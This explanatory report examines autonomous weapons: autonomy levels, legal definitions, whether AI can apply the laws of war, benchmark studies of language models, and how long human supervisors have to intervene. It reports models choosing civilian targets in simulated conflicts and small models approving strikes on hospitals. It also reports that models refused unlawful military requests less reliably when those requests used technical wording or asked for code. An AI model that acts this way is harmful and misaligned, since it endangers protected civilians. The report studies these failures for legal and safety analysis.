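The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It objected that levels draw attention to the computer, even though results depend on how the computer and its operators work together. Levels also imply that machine intelligence comes in separate steps, and that designers can build a vehicle to work at one level for a whole mission. In practice, some functions may need a human while others run by themselves.

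The board proposed a framework for dividing decisions between people and software in each phase of a mission and at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the commander, and for weighing what the military gains and loses with each division.

The lock-on drone supports the objection to rating whole missions, since any single level for its flight is misleading. But the objection is much weaker when a level describes one function at one moment. "Level 1 for choosing the target, at least 7 for steering" is short, accurate and easy to compare with another drone's levels.

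Baker and Phillips defend levels mainly as a way to communicate with lawmakers, officials and the public. They concede that their levels are of little help to spacecraft designers. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page on autonomous vehicles, adds that levels are useful because different rules can apply to different levels and because planners sometimes have to forecast what a system will be able to do.

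Autonomy levels work for cars. The line between levels 2 and 3 marks whether drivers have to keep watching the road, and legislators can use it to assign liability. The levels work because there is one task, driving, and the manufacturer declares the conditions in which the system can do it. Weapons have several tasks, and the scale for cars doesn't include the one that matters most to the law, choosing what to attack.

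A profile avoids many of these problems, but raters can disagree about profiles too. Cihon and colleagues had three people rate ten software agent applications on five attributes by reading their code. Overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on the range of actions an application could take. They leave open whether a system that asks for approval at every small step is less autonomous than one that asks once, after trying several things on its own, a question that also applies to weapons.

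These raters could see the code. Assigning a level would be harder for an investigator who had only a burnt circuit board, and harder still for a legislator who had only a brochure. Like the loop terms, levels seem worth keeping to describe single functions but not whole weapons.

### Definitions built from parts

Lundgren and Wood apply similar reasoning to legal definitions. They find the American and ICRC definition too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines, missile defences and armed drones alike. Read literally, it could also include a combat dog, or a chatbot that picks people online and "engages" them with propaganda. The definition also refers to what a weapon "can" do, so a strict reader might exempt a broken one.

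Stricter definitions of autonomy can be worse. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Hardly any weapon would have met that standard, so the promise barely constrained Britain. The ministry has since softened the definition. Other proposals call a weapon autonomous only if it can change its own programming. Lundgren and Wood object that such a weapon would almost certainly fail the legal requirements for testing, so adopting this definition would settle the debate about legality in advance.

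Their alternative starts with a broad base definition, which covers any machine-based weapon system that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add details to suit their purpose, such as the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether its designers meant it to kill, and whether it works in a swarm. A treaty might ban weapons that select people as targets and permit those that select only incoming missiles, even though both meet the base definition.

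This would separate the ship's gun from the drone with target selection. The US directive distinguishes the two only by supervision. It is also more precise than the definition a UN group of governmental experts agreed on in 2026, which covers weapons able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". As Lundgren and Wood point out, falling debris from an intercepted drone can also kill people, so that wording may cover purely defensive weapons.

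The scheme does not define its autonomy levels. One of its parts reads "with autonomy of level n", but whoever writes the definition has to choose the scale, so all the disagreements in the table remain. The part for functions can also widen the category, although a refinement should narrow it. It replaces the words "identify, select, and engage" with whatever functions the user names. If the user names only tracking and steering, a lock-on drone counts as an autonomous weapon even though it does not meet the base definition.

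Definitions also pose a political problem that better wording won't solve. A state that wants to keep a certain weapon has a strong incentive to choose criteria that exclude it. Lundgren and Wood want states to be open about what they hope to achieve with a definition.

### Software that directs many vehicles

All of these schemes can rate a single vehicle, but the choice of target may happen elsewhere. Suppose software at a headquarters assigns ten remotely steered drones to ten targets, and each pilot attacks the target shown on the screen. Every drone is at level 0 or 1, even though a machine picked all ten targets.

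Some scales try to cover groups by adding levels at the top. Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed 11 levels for uncrewed aircraft in 2002, with roughly the lower half for single aircraft and the upper half for groups. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, object that this requires each aircraft to be highly autonomous before it can join a group. A simple vehicle can be useful in a group that is highly autonomous as a whole, just as a relay satellite can pass on data without interpreting it. They prefer to rate the group separately, using the same six levels, and to give the ground station its own rating.

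CSIS argues for a comparable division in weapons. Bondar and Mande distinguish autonomy on board the vehicle from a second layer of software that combines information from many sensors, assigns tasks and tracks all the drones. By their count, an FPV strike currently takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drones. Its Delta system, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, now helps keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe and analyse live video with AI. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

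Bondar and Mande want the US directive to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. They expect such software to work without a human in the loop "soon", but they do not describe Delta as already choosing targets and ordering strikes by itself.

There is still a strong case for including the software. The directive's test is about who selects the target, and it would be strange to exempt a weapon because the selection happens on a server. Lundgren and Wood note that NATO's glossary already counts related equipment, services and personnel as parts of a weapon system. Bondar and Mande urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, and they want the software to go through the same checks as the munitions.

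However, their proposal defines its scope in two very different ways. The formal definition includes only software that both selects and engages targets without a human. They later extend the scope to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that sorts drone video or plans a supply route, and a category that broad would be nearly useless for deciding what needs special approval.

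In the most likely near-term arrangement, which lies between the two versions, software proposes a target, a person accepts it, and a pilot or lock-on module carries out the attack. The formal definition excludes this arrangement because a human still intervenes. Separate ratings for choosing the target and carrying out the attack would at least make it visible. On the 1978 scale, the headquarters software would be at level 5 for choosing the target, while the drone that attacks it could still be at level 1.

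## Whether a machine can weigh the context of an attack

Autonomy scales can record that software chose a truck as a target, but not whether the attack was lawful. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target during the trip and normally becomes a civilian object again afterwards, even if it looks the same throughout. Attacking it is therefore a context-rich decision, one that depends on the surrounding situation as well as the truck's appearance.

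The laws of war, also known as international humanitarian law, leave legal judgments about an attack to people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that commanders and soldiers must decide whether an attack is lawful and answer for it.

### What the law requires of an attacker

Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. An object is military if it contributes effectively to the enemy's operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. Tanks, radars and warships generally qualify by their nature, but a hotel may qualify only while troops are staying in it.

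People are harder to classify. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Attacking the thief is unlawful if the motive is personal gain but can be lawful if the thief is helping the enemy, and a drone's camera would record the same theft in both cases.

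Attackers must also spare soldiers who surrender or are too wounded or sick to fight. No single gesture means surrender everywhere. Belgium and France, for example, take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it to mean a wish to negotiate.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software may identify a tank correctly and with high confidence without estimating how many people are in the house next to it. The attacker also has to consider foreseeable later effects, such as a hospital losing power, and the military advantage of destroying the tank at that moment. According to *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), proportionality depends on the current situation, and weighing it will usually involve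 some human control.

Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. According to the ICRC, instructions given before launch are not enough by themselves.

| Duty | Information it requires | What an onboard detector has |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only fighters and military objects | Who a person is and what they are doing; how someone is using an object now | A class and a position, often enough for a tank but rarely for a truck or a person |
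| Spare people who surrender or cannot fight | Gestures and injuries, and what they mean in the situation | Usually nothing, unless developers trained it on such images |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Who is nearby, including out of sight; later effects; the value of the target today | At most a count of visible people and vehicles |
| Call off the attack when facts change | Fresh information from every available source | New images, but no outside reports once the link fails |

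### An armed man beside an ambulance

Suppose a drone has lost its link and is 300 metres from a man holding a rifle beside an ambulance. At 20 metres per second, it will reach him in 15 seconds. After five seconds, he drops the rifle.

| What is happening | Lawful target before? | Lawful target after? |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy soldier is surrendering | Yes | No |
| A bullet has hit an enemy soldier, who can no longer fight | Yes | No |
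| An enemy soldier is freeing his hands to load ammunition into the ambulance | Yes | Yes |
| An army medic is freeing his hands to lift a stretcher | No | No |

The medic is protected throughout, because medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. In the other three cases, the man is a lawful target at first, but an attack must also be proportionate, given the people who may be inside the ambulance.

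With the camera from the earlier example of a distant tank, a metre-long rifle covers about 8 pixels when the man drops it. Dropping it may change his legal status, but a detector that only has a class for "person" will draw the same box around him before and after, with about the same score.

A developer could add an "armed person" class and have the drone turn away when it no longer detects a rifle. This would spare the surrendering soldier and the wounded one. But the drone could still attack the medic before he puts down his rifle, or a soldier who surrenders with his rifle above his head.

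The ambulance is easier because a rule to protect it requires only recognition, not judgement. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector picking out red cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. A rule against attacking anything near a red cross would protect the man in all four cases. It would also protect the soldier misusing the ambulance, and it would fail if mud covered the marking.

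Most people whom the law protects carry no protective marking. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) notes that a machine would have to recognise them by their condition, such as being wounded or unarmed, and distinguish them from soldiers lying in ambush.

A human pilot would see the same few pixels, often in a worse picture, but can call off the attack for a reason no developer thought of.

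### The case that machines could do better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot a man reaching for a phone, because waiting to see whether it is a gun could be fatal. A robot can wait, since losing a robot is better than killing a civilian. It also has no anger or desire for revenge. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a separate part of the software that would block any attack that broke its rules. He wanted machines to do better than human soldiers, a much easier standard to meet than perfection.

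This argument is weaker for drones than for robots that replace infantry. An FPV pilot several kilometres away is in no danger from the man on the screen and so can also wait, though the pilot may still be tired or angry. An ethical governor can only apply its rules to what the rest of the software has recognised. If the detector misses a surrender, the governor won't apply its rule against attacking people who surrender.

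Machines are also fast, but Stories of Purpose's *AI in the battlefield* warns that faster operations can leave less time to check information and take precautions. It adds that accuracy in tests may not carry over to real situations. Vehicle detectors, for example, lost accuracy when researchers moved them to unfamiliar conditions.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the laws of war, argues that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as a category. In a desert or at sea, there may be no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. Elsewhere, a commander could estimate the likely harm in advance, as armed forces already do for ordinary strikes, and give the weapon a conservative limit. Schmitt also argues that if an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, the duty to take precautions could require a commander to use it.

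The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the same duty. The law may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene if using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. Both arguments are sound, but neither side can show that the duty favours its weapon without comparing how often pilots and drones attack the wrong target under the same conditions.

Setting a numerical limit in advance also has critics. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces the use of numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI, and stresses that attackers have to take precautions before and while they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could gradually weaken if states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment. Schmitt's side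 can answer that human planners use numbers as well, but a planner can revise an estimate when a bus arrives, while a drone without a link has to keep the limit it was given.

### The case that machines judge badly

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, argued that robots could not tell civilians from fighters because they lacked adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that programmers could turn into code, and the common sense to understand a situation. The ICRC similarly argues that no target profile is likely to cover every sign that someone is protected, because people can behave in countless ways in a war.

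The best reply to Sharkey's objection is that a model can learn from examples, much as soldiers do in training, so nobody has to write down a complete definition. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* classes the recognition of protected symbols, surrender and people who can no longer fight as problems that range from easy to difficult, "but not impossible". Its demonstration covers only the easy end of that range. Still, the reply means that experiments can test part of the objection.

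### Experiments on legal judgement

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models apply the laws of war. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Three language models then scored the answers against checklists written by experts in military law. The compliance score is the share of legal tests in which a model gave a lawful recommendation.

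| Model | Compliance | Compliance at 4 bits | Time per decision at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 20.3 s |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 18.4 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 17.1 s |

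The bottom three models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, small enough for a drone to carry. At 4 bits they take up about 2 GB or less, but they also scored worst at that precision. They were slow even on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor. The fastest of them needed 17 seconds, in which a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover about 340 metres.

In most violations, the model overlooked a legal problem rather than mentioning it and then ignoring it. The best large model identified 90 percent of the relevant legal constraints, and Llama-3.2-3B only 25 percent. Small models frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Asking models to reason step by step raised compliance by 3.8 points on average, but Qwen3.5-4B's compliance was still only 42.4 percent.

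The lowest scores may exaggerate how often small models recommend something unlawful. The definition requires a lawful recommendation, so an answer with no usable recommendation may also count as a failure. The three models used as judges were among the nine tested, although they agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time on 27 sample cases. The large models were current in early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

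The test also has two limitations that matter for the dispute between Arkin and Sharkey. Officers did not answer the same scenarios, so there is no human score to compare with the 92 percent. And the models received the facts in writing, whereas a drone would have to work them out from its sensors.

When Li and colleagues removed some of those facts, the models made worse tactical decisions. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, on a scale of 0 to 1, with 40 percent of the sentences missing, and to 0.52 with 60 percent missing. Contradictory reports lowered its score more, to 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent of the information. The models often relied on whatever simple facts remained, such as the number of troops, rather than becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. This is the reverse of Arkin's hope that a machine in doubt would hold its fire, though a developer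 could train a model specifically to do so.

Models are better at recognising obviously unlawful orders. In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), most models refused such requests, though less reliably when the prompts used technical language or asked for code. An explicit order to attack civilians includes the fact that makes it unlawful, but on a battlefield the difficulty is noticing that fact.

A model may also choose unlawful targets by itself over a long series of decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated conflicts, in each of which one model played all six countries for 14 turns. The available actions included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 percent.

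The six countries could each take three actions per turn, for a total of 252 per run, and Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per run. Such strikes were a small share of all actions, but one is enough to be a war crime. These are older models playing governments rather than flying drones, so the percentages are little guide to how an attack drone would behave. The large differences between models are more informative, because they mean that choosing a model is partly choosing how much legal risk to accept.

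### Experiments on reading aerial scenes

A drone that applied the law perfectly would still have to understand what its camera shows. *MM-UAVBench* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 5,702 multiple-choice questions about real drone images and videos, mostly of civilian scenes. People answered a random tenth of the questions for comparison. The best model can differ from row to row in the table.

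| Task | People | Best model | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 80.4% | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| Reading signs and other text | 76.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| Describing the scene | 89.8% | 89.5% | 85.6% |
| Working out what someone intends | 88.7% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Predicting what will happen next | 100% | 72.9% | 61.5% |

Guessing would have scored about 25 percent overall. The models could read a sign as well as people, but they were much worse at working out intentions, which the drone beside the ambulance would need to do. They sometimes confused attackers with defenders.

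Small models had much less of a disadvantage here than in the legal test. Qwen3-VL-8B, whose 8 billion parameters take up 4 GB at 4 bits each, scored only 4.4 points below the best model overall and had the best score of any model on intentions. So a bigger onboard computer would help a drone much more with applying the law to a written description than with understanding the scene.

On questions about intentions, most models did no better with views from both the ground and the air than with the more useful of the two alone. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 79 percent with the ground view alone but 56 percent with both.

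Special training may narrow the gap. *UAV-VL-R1* (2025) adapts a model with 2 billion parameters to eight kinds of aerial question, because general models often do much worse on aerial images than on everyday ones. The models in Dai and colleagues' comparison are also at least about a year old. Their results are good evidence that small models of that generation could not judge intentions reliably, but they do not show that later small models will also fail.

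### Whether a machine should decide at all

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if machines judged perfectly. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, compares the decision to kill to a trial. A court has to consider the particular case, and replacing the judge with a machine, even an accurate one, would remove something that justice requires. Asaro argues that killing in war also requires a person to consider whether it is justified, and that people have a duty not to hand that judgment over to a machine.

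The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) similarly objects that sensors, software and machine processes would replace human decisions about life and death. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* lists humanitarian agencies' main concerns as the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility.

One objection is that the machine may judge badly, and the other is that a machine should not make the decision at all. A drone that attacked the wrong person half as often as the best pilots do would answer the first objection but not the second.

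The strongest reply is that rejecting such a drone would lead to more deaths. If pilots would kill 20 civilians where the drone would kill 10, insisting on pilots means ten more people die, and they have dignity too. Soldiers have also long killed without making a separate decision about each victim, as when an artillery crew shells a trench without knowing who is in it.

Asaro's supporters can answer that the crew at least chose that trench at that moment, while nobody chose the person a searching drone finds half an hour later. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. The objection seems strong for a weapon that targets people, weaker for one that targets crewed tanks, and very weak for one that shoots down missiles.

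If Asaro is right, the person who authorises an attack must actually consider the case, not just give formal approval. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic declined to let its language models be used for fully autonomous weapons. Villar (2026) replies in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that this red line may have ethical value, but that it seems to treat the mere presence of a human who authorises the attack as the main safeguard.

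### Judging the context before launch

A person can judge the situation before launch and limit the weapon so tightly that the judgement should still hold when it strikes. This is a middle position between trusting the machine's judgement and banning it from choosing targets. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that person has to ensure that every strike it might make during its entire period of operation, anywhere in its area of operation, would be lawful.

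The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It also recommends limiting how long, how widely and how often they can strike, and the situations in which they are used, such as only where no civilians are present. It adds that people should be able to supervise them and switch them off. For weapons without that option, the ICRC's position paper calls for a self-destruct or similar mechanism.

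A simple calculation shows why area and time matter. Suppose an area contains no civilians at launch, and that civilian vehicles then arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The probability that at least one arrives within *t* hours in an area of *A* square kilometres is

1 − e^(−*rAt*).

With an invented rate of one vehicle per square kilometre every two hours (*r* = 0.5), the results are:

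| Area | Time | Average number of arrivals | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 6 minutes | 0.05 | 5% |
| 4 km² | 6 minutes | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 km² | 1 hour | 0.5 | 39% |
| 4 km² | 1 hour | 2 | 86% |

In this model, doubling either the area or the time doubles the average number of arrivals. But real evacuees may arrive in convoys and mostly along roads, so a field could stay empty for hours while a road fills in minutes.

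The type of target matters at least as much. In the bottom row, a drone that looks for tanks and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles would raise one false alarm in about 25 flights. If it looks for trucks instead, and half of the civilian vehicles are trucks, it would raise about one per flight. A better detector would not solve this, because it would still correctly identify civilian trucks as trucks.

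How long a judgement remains valid also depends on the target. A tank usually remains a lawful target for as long as the enemy is using it. A requisitioned truck stops being one when the army stops using it, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. So even when a pilot chose the person to be attacked, that judgement can become outdated during a locked-on drone's 15-second final approach.

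Artillery has the same problem, since nobody can recall a shell when a soldier raises his hands. The ICRC says the law requires users to account for changes that are reasonably foreseeable. A surrender during the last few seconds of one attack may not be foreseeable, but if dozens of drones hunt soldiers for ten minutes each, some of those soldiers will probably be wounded or try to surrender.

The ICRC warns that if such weapons cannot recognise surrender or injury, using them in large numbers could violate the ban on fighting so that there are no survivors. The reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 comes close to the use the ICRC describes, because people limited the area and time but apparently not the type of target.

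The Zaporizhzhia attack would fail the ICRC's proposed limits for another reason. A propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature, and the station was in a city. The Swedish trial came much closer to meeting the limits, because the drone looked for military vehicles on a closed range.

Although their conclusions differ, Schmitt and the ICRC therefore both accept that an autonomous weapon can lawfully attack clearly military objects where there are no civilians. Their agreement covers many existing uses of such weapons, against missiles, radars and warships. But it excludes much of what would make a cheap autonomous drone attractive in Ukraine, where targets include soldiers on foot and ordinary trucks.

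### Who is responsible for a wrongful attack

A court cannot punish a drone that kills a medic. The developer who set the confidence threshold, the officer who chose the area and the soldier who launched the drone may each have followed the rules. Drinkall calls this a "responsibility gap", in which people and machines share a decision in a way that obscures who is responsible.

The ICRC holds that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack remain accountable for it, but a court may be unable to convict them. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an officer who relied in good faith on a misleading test report may have had neither. The state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

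*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the person in charge as a commander rather than an operator. Commanders set a goal and limits and let subordinates work out the details, but remain responsible for the result. Armies already hold commanders to account for units that they cannot watch all the time. But a human subordinate can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish one who commits a crime. With drones, the commander must also bear the share of responsibility that a human subordinate would have had.

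A commander can bear responsibility for an attack only with adequate information. If an officer launches 100 drones knowing that 5 percent of their attacks hit the wrong target, the officer cannot predict which attacks will go wrong, but can hardly call the errors unforeseeable. If nobody measured the error rate or passed it on, more of the blame belongs to the people who approved the weapon. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to show, in a way that others can verify, that their use of AI in targeting is lawful, and that companies should provide the information states need to do so. For an onboard model, that information would have to include the target profile, the threshold and the error rates in the conditions where the drone will fly.

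## What a human supervisor can still do in the time available

Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) ("Ukraine tests AI-based drones") reports that Ukrainian soldiers say people still make the decision to attack, even as drones find, follow and destroy targets. That would be true whether a supervisor had three minutes to examine one truck or three seconds. The supervisor has to act before a deadline, which is fairly easy to calculate.

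### How many seconds are left

The time a supervisor has to intervene is

time = distance to the target / speed − delays

A drone that recognises a target at 1 kilometre and flies at 30 metres per second reaches it in about 33 seconds. A total signal delay of three seconds, the upper end of what CSIS reports for FPV drones, leaves a supervisor about 30 seconds. If ten drones attack ten targets at once, a single supervisor has about three seconds for each.

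Jamming shortens the available time further, because a command has to reach the drone before it enters the jammed area. The table uses the same speed and delay, with a jammer that cuts the link 300 metres from the target.

| Distance at which the supervisor first sees the target | One drone | Ten drones at once | One drone, with jamming | Ten drones at once, with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 64 s | 6 s each | 54 s | 5 s each |
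| 1 km | 30 s | 3 s each | 20 s | 2 s each |
| 500 m | 14 s | 1.4 s each | 4 s | 0.4 s each |
| 300 m | 7 s | 0.7 s each | none | none |

These figures are generous because they assume that the supervisor is already looking at the right screen and loses no time moving between targets. *FleetScape* (2026), which studied people supervising fleets of inspection drones, allows about five seconds just for understanding the situation before taking manual control. That is longer than a supervisor with three seconds per target would have.

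A sensible supervisor would probably review three of the ten targets, for perhaps ten seconds each, rather than divide the time equally among all ten. What happens to the other seven depends on what the weapon is designed to do when nobody responds.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

Researchers usually estimate this with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used to gauge how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give it as

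vehicles per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. If a vehicle can manage alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its supervisor can help three others during those three minutes, and so can supervise four in total.

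The measurements in *FleetScape* allow a more realistic example. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interventions were take-offs after charging, which took 5 seconds, and the rest were either manual control (38 seconds) or changes of route (51 seconds). The average intervention therefore took between 22 and 28 seconds, so one person could handle 9 to 12 drones. (The 263 seconds cover the whole interval between interventions, so there is no need to add one.)

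Other estimates are similar. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit at 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search in which adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit.

The formula gives too high a number, though, because it assumes that people can work without a break. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Applying that limit lowers the estimate for the inspection drones from 9–12 to 6–8.

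The formula also leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting for attention. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. When they added waiting time to the formula, its estimate of how many aircraft one person could handle fell by 36 to 67 percent. Aircraft waited 35 seconds on average while the operator finished with another one, but more than four minutes when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help.

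The 36 percent reduction came from the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people tested each version, so the percentages are rough. But *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can handle, partly because people misjudge how long a robot can operate unattended.

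One person can supervise many more vehicles if careful supervision isn't required. *GURU* (2026) reports that one person supervised 100 robots in field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but that the measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. US civil rules, by contrast, let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

For attacks, the formula has a more basic flaw, because it assumes that vehicles need help at different times. Suppose each drone flies for ten minutes without help and then needs ten seconds of attention before it strikes. The formula gives 61 drones per person. But if they all arrive together, the supervisor has about 30 seconds and can review only three.

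*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* recommends giving one order to a whole group, which would reduce the supervisor's workload. This works well for sending ten drones to an area, but using one order to approve ten targets means the supervisor makes one judgement instead of ten.

### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A human supervisor may be required to approve each attack, allowed to veto it, or restricted to setting limits before launch. Approval and veto give nearly the same result when the link is good and there is plenty of time, but they differ when the supervisor is too slow or the link fails.

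| Arrangement | Supervisor runs out of time | Link fails before a response |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No attack | No attack |
| Veto | Attack | Attack |
| Limits set in advance | Attack, if within the limits | Attack, if within the limits |

Suppose ten drones each propose a target, two of the targets are wrong, and the supervisor has time to review only three, chosen at random, but judges those three correctly. If the drones need approval to attack, they attack no wrong targets but miss an average of 5.6 of the eight real ones. If they attack unless vetoed, they attack all eight real targets and an average of 1.4 wrong ones. If the link fails before any review, drones that need approval attack nothing, while drones that attack unless vetoed attack all ten targets, including the two wrong ones.

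An army that cares mostly about hitting targets therefore has a strong reason to prefer the veto. The comparison also shows why describing both arrangements simply as "human supervision" is misleading.

Limits on area and time work equally well with or without a communications link, but nobody can change them once the link is lost. With lock-on, the pilot approves the target but cannot withdraw that approval after the link fails.

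A vehicle's permissions can also change when it loses contact. Hepworth and colleagues imagine an uncrewed ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to ask for guidance if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent, and the vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without guidance. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

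Allowing a vehicle to act without human approval when its link fails is reasonable for an ambulance. The same rule would allow an armed vehicle to attack without approval whenever its link failed, and an enemy could cause that failure with a jammer.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three people. Patriot can wait for its crew's approval or, in automatic mode, fire unless the crew stop it.

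The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both airmen.

Several safeguards had failed by then. The criteria for that type of missile were very broad. The Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had no wider picture of the airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the Patriot system.

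A minute is twice as long as the supervisor has in the drone example. The British inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. Extra time would have helped mainly by bringing new information, rather than by allowing a longer look at the same symbol.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures. If that is right, the procedures were inadequate, and a crew that followed them more strictly would have made the same mistake.

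As a safeguard, commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist with over 35 years' experience of the system. Soon afterwards, radar interference created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The Patriot missile found no enemy missile and instead destroyed a US Navy F-18 that happened to be nearby.

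Hawley warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode. He blames naive trust in the system and training that was too short and relied too much on rote drills. In his view, a supervised weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The two shootdowns support this, although bad communications and a misunderstood order also contributed, and better-calibrated trust alone would not have fixed those problems.

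### Whether people trust AI too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject such advice when it should be followed.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to identify each pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

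People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them more careful.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, though, since the advice was often right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, barely better than guessing.

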